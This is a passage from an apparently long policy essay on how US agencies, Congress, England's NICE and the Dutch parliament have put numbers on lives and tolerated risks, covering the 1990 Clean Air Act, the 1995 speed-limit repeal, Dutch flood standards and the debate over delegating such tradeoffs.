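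The decision didn't change the Clean Air Act. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that presidents established this kind of analysis through executive orders. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said in an interview summarised by Bracewell (2026) that the agency must consider costs and benefits, but that no enforceable rule specifies how.

One reasonable argument for the change is that a dollar estimate can look more certain than the science behind it. Business groups had also complained for years that the EPA relied too heavily on reductions in fine particles to justify limits on other pollutants, such as mercury. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost and Benefit Considerations in Clean Air Act Regulations* found that estimated costs exceeded benefits for only two of 55 major rules issued between 2001 and 2016. Supporters can read this as evidence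 that the rules were good, while critics can argue that the method approved almost any rule.

The loss is larger because prevented deaths account for over 90% of the money value of reducing these two pollutants, according to a white paper by the EPA (2016). If the analysis leaves them out, the costs remain with few benefits to weigh against them. Joe Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, argued in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* (2026) that the public would lose important information about what cleaner air achieves.

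Uncertainty alone doesn't require an agency to drop the figure. It could publish a range, or use a break-even analysis, which asks how large the benefits must be to justify the cost. At $9 million per statistical life, the break-even point for the turbine rule is:

$22,600,000 ÷ $9,000,000 ≈ 2.5 deaths prevented a year

A reader could then judge whether the rule was likely to save three people a year without trusting a precise forecast.

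An earlier refusal to price lives nearly defeated a safety rule. In 1982 OSHA proposed requiring employers to warn workers about dangerous chemicals. Viscusi recounts that the agency considered lives too sacred to value, so it counted only the lost earnings and medical costs of the workers who would otherwise die. By that count the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. Viscusi then redid the analysis with a value of $3 million per statistical life, about ten times OSHA's figure. The benefits now exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

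### The price of a year of life

Health systems often count years of life instead of deaths. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. If a treatment costs £40,000 and gives a patient two extra QALYs, it costs £20,000 per QALY.

US law restricts the use of this measure. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health-insurance law, created a research institute to compare treatments but barred it from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for recommending them. The Act also bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using such a threshold to decide what to cover. A 2022 law that let Medicare negotiate drug prices also bars officials from using research in a way that treats extending the life of an older, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less.

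The main objection to QALYs is that they disadvantage disabled people. If analysts rate life with some disability at 0.6, ten more years of it count as six QALYs, while ten years in full health count as ten. At a limit of £30,000 per QALY, a health system would pay up to £180,000 to give a disabled patient those ten years and up to £300,000 to give them to a patient in full health. The objection is serious, but Congress responded by banning the threshold instead of choosing a fairer one. Medicare still trades money against health, without a published rate.

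England has published a rate for decades. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), founded in 1999, advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. For about twenty years it usually accepted treatments costing less than £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and wanted stronger reasons for those near or above £30,000. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise this range to £25,000–£35,000 in a deal with the United States on drug prices.

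NICE has had its own scandals, mostly over particular drugs. In 2008, patients and doctors protested when it provisionally rejected several kidney-cancer drugs. The next year NICE began accepting higher costs for some life-extending treatments for people close to death, and from 2010 a new government paid for some cancer drugs through a separate fund. Politicians made exceptions for patients the public could see, but kept the general threshold. NICE's first chairman served for more than a decade and its first chief executive for about twenty years.

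Budgets may explain part of the difference between the two countries. The National Health Service has a limited budget, so NICE can argue that money spent on one patient is taken from another, which is closer to a tragic tradeoff than a taboo one. Medicare pays for whatever covered treatment its patients receive, so a refusal looks more like saving money at a patient's expense. NICE is also an independent body that ministers can blame, and Parliament has never had to vote on the threshold.

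### A politician who said it aloud

In March 2020 Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, told Fox News that he would risk his life to protect the economy for his grandchildren. He was almost 70, and thought many other grandparents would make the same choice. A month later he said that "there are more important things than living". Critics across the country accused him of being willing to sacrifice old people. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, answered such arguments by saying his mother was not expendable.

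Patrick didn't withdraw the remarks. He had beaten his Democratic opponent, Mike Collier, by about five percentage points in 2018, and he beat Collier again in 2022 by about ten.

His remarks were milder than a numeric risk tolerance would have been, because he gave no number of deaths and counted himself among those at risk. Texas usually elects Republicans, many of whom opposed lockdowns, and the next election for his office was more than two years away. Even so, voters reelected him after he had openly weighed deaths against the economy.

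### What the scandals had in common

The EPA made similar age-based analyses in the 1990s, when Carol Browner ran it under President Clinton, but these drew less attention. Browner later said that no decisions had depended on them (Seelye and Tierney, 2003, *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies*).

Kniesner and Viscusi argue that an age discount returned in 2022 in the EPA's estimates of the harm from greenhouse gases. The agency multiplied a fixed value per year of life by the years a person had left. By their calculation, this values a life at about $12.6 million at age 40, $4.8 million at 70 and $2.8 million at 80. The discount at 70 is 62%, much larger than the one that caused the protests of 2003.

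As far as published accounts show, the main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Did the figure fall? | Group valued less | Organised opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA age discount, 2003 | Yes | People over 70 | Many | Withdrawn, then banned |
| EPA age-based analyses, 1990s | In some analyses | Older people | Few | Little attention |
| EPA general reduction, 2004–08 | Yes | None | Few until the press report | Reversed |
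| Transportation increase, 2008 | No, it rose | None | Few | Kept |
| EPA climate estimates, from 2022 | For older people | Older people | Few | Little attention |
| NICE threshold | No | None by name | Patients and drug companies | Kept, with exceptions |

A falling figure seems to anger people more than a low one, which fits negativity bias. But the 2004 fall went almost unnoticed for four years, until reporters compared the agency's documents. The EPA's 2026 decision suggests that removing a familiar figure can also anger people.

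Valuing one group's lives less than another's can also provoke protest. The second 2003 analysis valued younger people's lives at $3.7 million, 39% below the standard $6.1 million, but the protesters concentrated on the gap between old and young. Officials may avoid this reaction by describing a gap as a bonus for the group valued more. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at $23.2 million, twice its figure for an adult. Kniesner and Viscusi criticise the evidence for this, but adults don't seem to have objected to being valued half as much.

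Naming a group can't be enough to cause a scandal, since the age-based analyses of the 1990s and the climate estimates also named one. The clearest difference in 2003 was that opponents had a reason to publicise the figure. Environmental groups already distrusted Graham and believed the discount would weaken pollution rules. The EPA's later climate estimates were much higher overall than earlier ones and supported stricter rules, so the same groups had little reason to complain about how the agency valued 80-year-olds.

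The effect of an official's position is harder to assess, because almost everyone in these cases was appointed. Whitman, the public face of the EPA, received more of the protest than Graham, although Graham had done more to promote the method. An elected legislator would be at least as visible as Whitman and would have no other agency to blame.

### Quiet figures and lost votes

These comparisons rest on a few cases, and scandals are much easier to find than figures that nobody noticed, so judging only from famous cases would greatly exaggerate the danger of stating a number. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, 105 final US rules since 1995 have cited a value of a statistical life, and opponents rarely challenge the value in court. Even if ten of those rules had been involved in a scandal, about 90% would not have been.

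There is also a bias in the other direction, because officials who expect a figure to cause outrage may never publish it. The published figures may therefore be the less provocative ones. The 105 rules also contained prices for small reductions in risk, usually deep in a long document, rather than a tolerated number of deaths that an opponent could easily quote.

None of this evidence shows that stating a figure cost anyone votes. One protester in Los Angeles warned that "Seniors' votes will not be discounted 37%", but in exit polls Bush's share of voters aged 60 and over rose from 47% in 2000 to 54% in 2004. That increase doesn't show that the discount was harmless, because the administration had withdrawn it before the 2004 election, and the Iraq war, terrorism and a new Medicare drug benefit probably mattered far more to these voters. Patrick's re-election is also weak evidence, because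 voters were judging much more than two interviews.

Fear of losing votes can still influence officials who never find out whether they would have lost any. Whitman withdrew the discount within weeks of the first protests, about eighteen months before the next presidential election. A better test would compare the next election results of legislators who voted for a numeric risk tolerance with those of similar colleagues who voted against it.

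## When have legislatures voted on numbers, and what made it possible?

Unlike the EPA officials who set a dollar value on life, legislators face re-election, yet a few times they have voted with a figure for deaths in front of them. In 1990 the US Congress came close to writing a tolerated cancer risk into the Clean Air Act. In 1995 it repealed the national speed limit despite a forecast of thousands of extra deaths a year. The Dutch parliament went further in 2016, when it adopted flood standards based on a maximum yearly risk of death for each resident.

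### The Clean Air Act, 1990

From 1970 the Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". If a chemical may cause cancer at any dose, only zero emissions are completely safe, and a limit of zero could have closed factories. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) describes how the EPA put off the problem by listing few pollutants, and set standards for seven in twenty years.

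In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that "safe" didn't mean free of risk. The EPA first had to decide what risk was acceptable on health grounds alone, and could then consider cost when it added a margin of safety. The judges didn't specify an acceptable risk, but the EPA's 1989 rule on benzene presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person. The EPA also aimed to keep as many people as possible below one in a million.

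Environmental groups had traditionally distrusted risk assessment. But the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had brought the 1987 case, now wanted Congress to set the maximum risk because it thought the EPA was accepting too much. Industry groups had long urged agencies to use risk assessment but firmly opposed a fixed number in the statute. Rosenthal and colleagues call this "politics before principle". Each side seems to have judged the idea of a number by how strict it was likely to be.

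The number changed at almost every stage of the bill:

| Stage | Limit on lifetime cancer risk for the most exposed person |
|---|---|
| President Bush's bill, 1989 | None; the EPA would control "unreasonable" risks and could consider cost |
| Original Senate bill, 1989 | One in a million eventually; plants that missed an interim limit of one in 10,000 would close |
| Original House bill, 1989 | One in a million, with no interim limit |
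| Bill the Senate passed, April 1990 | A numeric limit, but only if Congress didn't enact an alternative first |
| Bill the House passed, May 1990 | No general limit; "ample margin of safety" as a fallback |
| Final law, November 1990 | One in a million as a trigger for further rules |

Senators on the subcommittee found it hard to agree on a number. A committee staff member told Rosenthal and colleagues that once they had agreed, industry attacked the way the EPA calculated the risk. The agency's method assumed that someone breathed the highest concentration near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. Suppose instead that the most exposed real person lives there for ten years and is at home for half of each day. If risk is proportional to exposure, that person's risk is much lower:

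(10 ÷ 70) × (1 ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 in 140,000

A plant's emissions could therefore violate a limit under one definition and easily meet it under the other. The revised Senate bill replaced the EPA's hypothetical person with "the most exposed actual person", which dismayed environmental groups.

Opponents also threatened a filibuster, and on 19 January 1990 Bush threatened to veto the bill because of its cost. According to Garrett and Winner's *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (1992), the Senate then argued about costs for a week, and the cancer-risk provisions were among the main disputes. On 1 February the majority leader, George Mitchell, withdrew the bill and began closed-door talks between Senate leaders and the administration. He brought back a cheaper version on 5 March.

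In the new version, a commission would study the problem and recommend legislation, and the numeric limit would take effect only if Congress failed to enact that legislation. This condition was meant partly to force a later vote, and it let senators support a number in 1990 while hoping it would never apply.

Senators then adopted 111 amendments. One, from Al Gore, removed a provision that would have let a plant reduce the remaining risk by buying the surrounding land instead of cutting its emissions. Critics called the empty areas this would create "dead zones". A weakness of limits based on the most exposed person is that a company can meet them by moving that person away.

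The Senate passed its bill by 89 to 11 and the House passed its own by 401 to 21. According to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*, negotiators from both chambers met from July to October to reconcile the two. The House approved the result by 401 to 25 and the Senate by 89 to 10. Both final votes were on a 328-page law that covered acid rain, smog, car exhaust and much else, so a voter couldn't tell from them what any member thought about cancer risk.

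### What "one in a million" does in the law

The negotiators kept the House's words and the Senate's number, but used the number for a different purpose. The EPA first sets standards that require factories to use good pollution controls. Under section 112(f), it then assesses the remaining risk. If the most exposed person still has a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, the EPA must issue further standards for that type of factory within eight years of the first ones. The further standards must provide "an ample margin of safety", the phrase that had caused the trouble since 1970.

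The one-in-a-million figure therefore determines when the agency must act and doesn't state a tolerated risk. This was unclear at the time. Garrett and Winner described the figure as a floor on the margin of safety. In the same journal that year, Wichers and colleagues wrote that it only required another round of regulation, and that Congress had "tossed the politically loaded" question of safety back to the EPA.

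A court settled the question eighteen years later. The EPA had reviewed 238 plants that made or used synthetic organic chemicals and found risks above one in a million, so it had to issue standards. At two plants the risk was about 100 in a million, the most the agency would presume acceptable. It readopted its existing rule unchanged. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the law required the EPA to bring the risk down to one in a million.

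They lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Silberman (2008) pointed out that Congress could easily have written a firm limit if it had wanted one, and had rejected the Senate's version in favour of the House's. He called the section "a deliberately ambiguous compromise". The number still had some effect, because the EPA had to hold a public rulemaking it might otherwise have skipped.

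A tolerated risk did enter the law, but less visibly. The next paragraph of section 112(f) preserves the EPA's earlier interpretation of the Act "set forth in the Federal Register of September 14, 1989". That page contains the benzene rule, which set a presumed limit of one in 10,000. In 2000 an EPA official told the Senate that the benzene approach was "congressionally endorsed", though he added that the EPA didn't treat one in 10,000 as a rigid line (Brenner (2000), *Testimony of Robert Brenner*). Congress had thus approved a figure 100 times looser than the one it printed, by citing a document that few voters would look up.

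In *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, Moore, who had been counsel to the Senate environment committee until 1989, objected to the concealment. He argued that Congress had turned a very strict law into a lenient one without changing a word of its health standard. But he exaggerated when he wrote that the new law allowed risks rivalling those of a car crash. In 1990 an American's lifetime chance of dying on the roads was roughly one in 80, more than 100 times the EPA's presumed limit.

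### Three studies and no number

Congress sent the questions it couldn't settle to three bodies. It asked the National Academy of Sciences how the EPA should estimate the strength of a carcinogen, and whether to calculate exposure for a hypothetical person or a real one. It asked a new commission to consider how the government should use risk assessment across all its laws. It required the EPA to report on how much risk remained after factories installed the first controls, what that risk meant for public health, and what it would cost to reduce. The EPA could also recommend legislation.

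The law's drafters had good reason to ask these scientific and practical questions. The answers came in three reports, published in 1994, 1997 and 1999, but Congress didn't then write a risk limit into section 112(f). If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, the reports should have made a numerical limit easier to adopt.

The bargaining fits blame avoidance less well. The Senate came close to agreeing on a number and then removing it before a public vote, but the legislative history shows little sign that senators feared voters would accuse them of accepting one cancer in a million. Much of the pressure came from industry and the White House. Bush threatened a veto because of the bill's cost, and opponents threatened a filibuster because they objected to the numeric limits themselves. Senators weakened the limit because it was too strict for people whose support they needed, and the result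 was vague, as one would expect from coalition bargaining.

Distrust of the executive helps explain why both original bills included a number. Environmental groups wanted one because the EPA had done so little. But that distrust was not enough to keep the number as a limit. Blame avoidance may explain why the one-in-10,000 figure survived only as a citation. Supporters of the stricter limit could tell voters that "one in a million" was in the law, while industry kept a standard it could accept.

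### The speed limit, 1995

Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in 1974 to save fuel during the oil crisis. States that allowed higher speeds risked losing federal highway money. Traffic deaths fell sharply that year, partly because people drove less, and supporters increasingly defended the limit as a safety measure. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways.

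The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 wanted to return the decision to the states. They attached the repeal to a bill that designated a national highway network and released billions of dollars for roads. Opponents had a very quotable number, because federal transport officials had estimated that repeal could cause about 6,400 extra deaths a year. Spread over some 266 million Americans, this was an average yearly risk of:

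6,400 ÷ 266,000,000 ≈ 1 in 42,000

That is about 24 times the one in a million a year below which Britain's HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable.

Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey led an attempt to keep a federal limit, but the Senate defeated it in June by 65 votes to 35. The majority included both Democrats and Republicans. The House later rejected a similar proposal by a wider margin. President Clinton objected to the repeal but signed the bill in November.

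Supporters of repeal mainly argued that state governments cared about safety too and knew their own roads better, which made the vote a question of who should decide. They seldom argued that faster journeys were worth 6,400 lives. Some denied the forecast, saying that most drivers already ignored the limit and that cars and roads had become safer. They had some support from research by the economists Charles Lave and Patrick Elias, who had concluded in 1994 that the higher limit of 1987 reduced statewide death rates, perhaps because it drew traffic onto safer highways and let the police concentrate on other dangers.

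Most states soon raised their limits, and Montana went back to having no numerical limit for cars in daylight. Total road deaths rose only slightly, from 41,817 in 1995 to 42,065 in 1996, and deaths per mile driven fell. Many people took this as proof that the forecast had been wrong.

National totals are a poor test, though, because deaths per mile had been falling for decades and would probably have fallen further without the repeal. In 1998 the federal road-safety agency estimated that states which raised their limits in 1996 had about 350 more deaths on interstate highways that year than past trends implied, an increase of 9%. The public-health researchers Lee Friedman, Donald Hedeker and Elihu Richter later attributed 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005 to higher limits, or roughly:

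12,545 ÷ 10 ≈ 1,250 a year

By this estimate, the repeal caused more than a thousand deaths a year, about a fifth of the number forecast. Few of the victims' families could have known that the repeal was the cause, since nobody can tell which crashes would have been survivable at a lower limit.

The repeal vote is evidence against any theory that legislators never support a measure once someone has estimated how many deaths it will cause. Members voted on the record, with the estimate in the newspapers, and won easily. But they also used several of the methods that Weaver described. The bill contained no figure for deaths, provided money for roads, and left the decision to state legislatures, so a state that raised its limit would share any blame for what followed. Members therefore voted for the repeal despite an estimate of deaths, which is easier than voting to approve a specific number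 of deaths.

Millions of drivers could also notice the benefit of a higher limit every day, while most regulatory savings appear only as slightly lower prices. The drivers who enjoyed the higher speed also ran the risk, and most of them probably thought they drove well enough to be safe. Members who voted for repeal could expect some credit from these drivers, which made the possible blame easier to bear.

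### Dutch flood protection, 2017

Much of the Netherlands would flood without dikes, dunes and dams. In 1953 a North Sea storm broke through the dikes in the south-west and killed 1,836 people. An expert committee then recommended how high a storm tide the defences should withstand. For the most populous part of the coast, it chose a level expected once in 10,000 years. A 1996 law included such a figure for each protected area, so members of parliament were used to seeing small probabilities in flood legislation long before 2017.

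The older standards described water levels, not the danger to people. A dike can fail before water reaches the top, for example when water seeps underneath and washes away the sand. A breach is also far more dangerous beside a deep, crowded polder than beside empty fields. The standards in force since January 2017 start from the consequences of a flood. By 2050, everyone living behind the main flood defences should have a yearly risk of dying in a flood of at most one in 100,000.

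Engineers derive the standard for a dike by working backwards from this figure. A resident's yearly risk is:

chance of a flood × share of people who fail to get out × chance that someone who stays dies

Suppose that a flood in some area would kill 1% of those still there, and that 20% of residents could leave in time. The highest permissible chance of a flood is:

(1/100,000) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01) = 1 in 800 a year

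If the area is deep and floods quickly, so that 5% of those who stay would die, the dike must be five times as reliable, with a flood chance of no more than 1 in 4,000. Along a river, where people may have days of warning, perhaps 75% could leave. If 1% of those who stay would die, a flood chance of 1 in 250 would be enough. These figures are illustrative, but they show how the same limit on risk to people can lead to very different limits on the chance of flooding.

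The individual limit is only a minimum. Analysts also compared the cost of stronger dikes with the damage they would prevent, including deaths, which they valued at about €6.7 million each. Where the comparison justified a stricter standard, that standard generally applied. The government tightened some standards further where a single flood could kill very many people or disable something vital to the country. Most stretches of dike ended up with a standard between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 a year.

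Parliament took years to adopt these numbers. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, a Dutch government committee recommended much stronger flood protection. Research institutes then calculated deaths and costs for the whole country, and in 2013 the responsible minister, Melanie Schultz van Haegen, proposed the one-in-100,000 limit to parliament. The government worked out the details with the provinces and the regional water boards, elected bodies that maintain most of the dikes. In 2016 parliament amended the Water Act with broad support across parties.

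The Act listed a flood probability for each stretch of dike. The government had derived these probabilities from a policy that included the risk of death, and had openly explained how many deaths per 100,000 people they were designed around. But even here, members voted directly on the chance of a flood, not the risk of death. Since 2024, after a general reform of planning law, the dike standards have been in a government decree.

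Nobody had to defend a national death toll either. If ten million people each faced exactly the maximum risk, the expected toll would be:

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 deaths a year

The expected number of drownings is far lower because most people are much safer than the limit requires. But a law "permitting up to 100 drownings a year" would probably have been harder to pass than one offering everybody the same basic protection.

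### Comparing the three votes

| | Clean Air Act, 1990 | Speed limit, 1995 | Dutch floods, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | People living near factories | Road users | People living behind dikes |
| Who gains from accepting it | Industry and its customers | Mostly the same road users | Taxpayers, including the same residents |
| Effect on protection | The proposed limit would have tightened it | Loosened it | Tightened it in most places |
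| Where the number came from | EPA practice and advocates | Federal forecast, used by opponents | Government experts |
| Did parties share the vote? | Yes, on the whole bill | Partly | Yes |
| Number in the final text | A trigger, plus a citation to a tolerated risk | None | A flood probability for each stretch of dike |

Almost everything about the Dutch case made the vote easier. The number meant more safety, so members could claim credit for it. The danger came from the sea and the rivers, and no company profited from the deaths the standard still allowed. Experts had supplied the figures, and the parties shared responsibility for them. Dutch voters also choose among national party lists, so an opponent has less to gain from attacking one member's vote than in an American district.

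The Dutch case is evidence against a strong taboo on weighing lives against money. The government openly used a price on life to help set the standards, and this doesn't seem to have caused anything like the American protests of 2003. That may be partly because the analysis led to stronger dikes and the limit on individual risk was the same for old and young. Blame avoidance fits the case better, because it predicts that legislators will vote for a number when they can claim credit and the blame is widely shared.

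The Clean Air Act shows that legislatures won't always adopt a number that tightens protection. The proposed limit would have made people near factories safer, but an organised industry would have paid for it and had allies who could block the bill. Dutch taxpayers also paid for stronger dikes, but the cost was spread over the whole country and many years. The speed-limit vote suggests that a majority will loosen protection despite a forecast of deaths when the gains are popular and someone else makes the final decision.

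We can't tell from three cases which of these conditions matters most, because the votes differ in country, decade and type of danger. The cases are also exceptions that became well known, and two of them don't quite count as votes on a number. New Jersey's drinking-water law of 1984 is a clearer example of a legislature voting for a tolerated risk of cancer. As with the Dutch standards, the number made people safer, and the law allowed for what was technically feasible.

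## Should legislatures be made to vote openly on such tradeoffs?

Members of Congress can usually choose whether to vote on a tradeoff that involves deaths, and they mostly vote when they can claim credit or share the blame. Legal scholars disagree about whether members should have that choice. Critics of delegating these decisions to agencies say voters can't consent to a tradeoff their representatives never vote on. Defenders of delegation think elected presidents and open agency procedures serve the public better than a roll call would.

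### The argument from consent

The leading critic of delegation is David Schoenbrod, a law professor who once represented the Natural Resources Defense Council. In *Delegation and Democracy*, Schoenbrod (1999) argues that the US Constitution was designed to make members answer for the burdens of laws as well as the benefits. A law needs a majority in both houses, and a fifth of the members can demand a recorded vote, so voters know whom to blame. Fiorina explains why members prefer to let an agency impose the burdens, and Schoenbrod adds that this deprives voters of a right. Members can help both a factory owner who finds the agency's rule too strict and a neighbour who finds it too lax, because nobody publicly records such favours.

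Schoenbrod's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which told the EPA to protect health with a margin of safety. *Consent of the Governed* (Schoenbrod, 2019) quotes Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief author, who later admitted that the law assumed some level of pollution was harmless, "although we knew at the time it was inaccurate". Congress therefore knew people would still fall ill at whatever limit the EPA chose, but it took credit for protecting everyone.

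If the bill had set the number of pounds of sulphur a factory could emit, a member could have proposed a different number. Schoenbrod thinks such floor fights inform voters, because newspapers report them and how local representatives voted. The 1970 Act passed almost unanimously. Members fought over only a few parts, including a 90% cut in three pollutants from new cars, which Congress had written as a rule rather than a goal.

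The reform proposed in *Separation of Powers and the Powers That Be* (Schoenbrod, 1986) wouldn't necessarily produce a vote on deaths, though. It would require Congress to state rules of conduct, and a limit by weight is such a rule. Congress could limit the toxic ingredient in the product from the earlier examples to five grams, and few voters would learn that 340 people a year would die. Schoenbrod also suggests that Congress could ask an agency to draft a law and analyse its consequences. Members would then have an estimate of deaths when they voted, as they did on the speed limit in 1995.

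### The defence of delegation

Jerry Mashaw, another law professor, doubts that voters learn much from specific votes. In passages from *Greed, Chaos, and Governance* (1997) that Schoenbrod quotes, Mashaw says that people elect a representative to deal with issues that haven't come up yet. Whether she is generally pro-labour or pro-business is a better guide to what she will do than how she voted on one clause of a bill she didn't control. Legislators can also mislead voters about a detailed law as easily as about a vague one, since few people read either. And if voters dislike delegation, they can remove the members who delegate.

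Schoenbrod answers that voters are rarely offered a candidate who wouldn't delegate. When Republicans in Congress thought the EPA was too strict, they proposed delegating in a way that made strict rules harder to adopt, rather than writing the rules themselves. The speed-limit vote also counts somewhat against Mashaw. Democrats and Republicans both voted for repeal, so a voter who knew only a senator's general leanings could easily have guessed that senator's vote wrong.

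Mashaw's stronger argument is that broad laws let a new president's administration change the rules to suit the voters who elected it, without waiting for Congress. Rao (2021), who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, similarly considers presidential control essential to democratic accountability for agencies' decisions. Schoenbrod objects that presidents don't have to sign agency rules and can disown them. Voters also judge a president on wars and many other issues, while a single local issue could move 5% of the vote from a member of Congress to a challenger, narrowing the member's margin by ten points.

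The "senior death discount" of 2003 supports Mashaw on this point, because the Bush administration dropped it before Congress voted. But people could protest only because the EPA had published the figure. Requiring agencies to publish the deaths they expect under each rule might therefore achieve much of what Schoenbrod wants, even if Congress doesn't vote.

In *Delegation and Democracy*, a companion to Schoenbrod's article of the same main title, Schuck (1999) argues that delegating is itself a policy choice. Committees, companies and campaigners fight over how much freedom a bill gives an agency because they know it may determine how well the law works. On this view, a member who votes to ban "unreasonable" risks has taken a position, and voters can hold the member to account for it. Schuck also thinks that ordinary people can take part more effectively at an agency than in Congress, because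 only the agency proposes the specific limit that will affect them.

Schoenbrod replies that legislators have a conflict of interest when they decide whether to delegate, because they are also deciding whether to take the blame. He adds that the stakes become clear only at the agency because Congress has avoided them, and that most citizens can't afford the lawyers and experts they would need to influence a rule. This last objection is especially strong for statistical lives, since the people who will die can't know it in time to take part in the rulemaking.

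Schuck's most serious challenge to open votes is that members of Congress already think too much about the next election. They neglect problems that require sacrifices now for benefits later, and a recorded vote on deaths would increase the pressure that makes them timid. Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment supports him, because participants who had to answer publicly for their decision were more eager to put it off.

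An open vote could also be less well reasoned. Legal Planet's *The Misleading Argument Against Delegation* (2016) points out that Congress, unlike an agency, can act without explaining itself or producing evidence. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's limit for benzene because the agency hadn't shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit. If Congress had written the same limit into a statute, no court could have rejected it for that reason.

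Courts are unlikely to settle the dispute by forcing Congress to vote. *Politics and the Principle That Elected Legislators Should Make the Laws* (Schoenbrod, 2002) attributes the Supreme Court's reluctance to do so to fear of a political backlash, above all from legislators. One of Schoenbrod's examples of delegation was a charge on telephone bills whose rate a federal agency sets. The Court upheld it six to three in 2025. By 2019 Schoenbrod had accepted that delegation would never disappear completely.

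### Tragic choices

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the law professors Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt give a reason for concealment that has little to do with re-election. A society that must ration a life-saving treatment, or decide who will fight a war, has to let some people die and choose which ones, even though it believes that life is priceless and that people are equal. According to *Fair allocation systems* (2022), the book describes four ways to choose: markets, politically accountable bodies, lotteries and custom. Custom is a way of running the other three out of public view.

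Every method sacrifices some value. Markets favour the rich, and an accountable committee has to explain why one person deserves to live more than another. A lottery avoids that judgment but ignores differences that matter to people, such as whether a patient has small children. Calabresi and Bobbitt argue that societies therefore move from one method to another as the faults of the current one become intolerable. The American draft followed this pattern. During the Civil War, men could pay substitutes to serve for them. Local boards later chose who served, and in the 1960s they excused many college students. In 1969 the government introduced a lottery.

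Concealing a tradeoff can protect values in a similar way. A legislature that requires "feasible" safety can go on affirming that no life has a price, and a community that believes this may take better care of its members. But concealment sacrifices honesty. Calabresi and Bobbitt accept that "subterfuge may bring us peace, for a while", but they think people need honesty to know what they are accepting. They take seriously both the harm of hiding the choice and the harm of making it openly, so their view doesn't fully support either side of the delegation debate.

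One of their main examples is dialysis, which uses a machine to clean a patient's blood. In the early 1960s Seattle had far fewer machines than patients who would die without one. A committee of local citizens chose who would be treated, considering factors such as their jobs, families and church attendance. *Life* magazine described the committee in 1962, and many readers were appalled. Ten years later Congress made Medicare pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it. The Senate approved this by 52 votes to 3 after about half an hour of debate.

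Publicity helped end a cruel system, and the new law saved many lives. But the publicity didn't lead Congress to decide how much a year of life was worth. Dialysis soon cost far more than expected, and patients with other expensive diseases got no such guarantee.

### When the number is zero

Legislators who have to say how many deaths are acceptable may do what Congress did for kidney patients and refuse to accept any. Zero is the easiest number to defend in a campaign, but a law that allows no deaths may be too strict to work, or Congress may suspend it.

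Both have happened under the Delaney Clause of 1958, on food additives, and a similar ban on cancer-causing colourings from 1960. In the 1980s the FDA tried to allow a dye called Orange No. 17, because it estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion. If all 340 million Americans faced that risk, the expected toll would be:

340,000,000 ÷ 19,000,000,000 ≈ 0.018 cancers in 70 years

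That is about one cancer every 3,900 years. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed no exception, however small the risk.

In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused cancer in rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, and Congress suspended the ban within months. It renewed the suspension for years, and scientists later concluded that the result in rats didn't apply to people. In 1996 Congress also exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, replacing the zero-risk standard for them with "a reasonable certainty of no harm".

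Schoenbrod could reply that zero is attractive mainly when somebody else has to impose the costs. If Muskie's colleagues had had to set a zero emission limit for every factory, members from industrial districts would have fought it on the floor. That is probably true of factories, but Congress itself voted for zero in the Delaney Clause. Chemists in 1958 couldn't detect very small amounts of a substance, so members could vote for zero without knowing how much they were banning.

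Sweden has made better use of zero as a long-term goal. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, which aims for nobody to die or be seriously injured on the roads. In 2009 it backed an interim target of halving deaths by 2020, to no more than 220 a year. There were 204 deaths in 2020, although the pandemic had reduced traffic. Members had supported a number above zero as a step towards fewer deaths, not as a level they would accept permanently. The target didn't make those 220 deaths lawful or oblige the government to prevent any beyond them.

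### Ways to get a vote despite the blame

If legislators won't volunteer for such votes, a procedure might make them easier to hold or harder to avoid. Four possible procedures differ in what happens when the legislature does nothing, and in who else can take the blame:

| Procedure | If the legislature does nothing | Who shares the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Base-closure commission | The whole package takes effect | The commission and the president |
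| REINS Act | The agency's rule never takes effect | The agency, but members must vote on each major rule |
| Expert proposal | Usually the old limit remains | The experts |
| Citizens' assembly | The recommendation lapses | Citizens picked by lot |

The commission that Weaver described has worked well for closing military bases. Almost no major American base closed in the decade before 1988, when Congress first used the procedure. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 installations. Members from affected districts could vote to reject a list, knowing that they would lose. The House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the last list. But Congress has to approve each round, and it has refused several Pentagon requests for another one.

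Tolerated deaths pose a different political problem from closures. A package of closures hurts a few districts badly and saves money for the rest, so most members have a reason to let it pass. The product's 340 deaths a year would be spread over 435 House districts, an average of fewer than one in each, and every member would fear the same advertisement attacking their vote.

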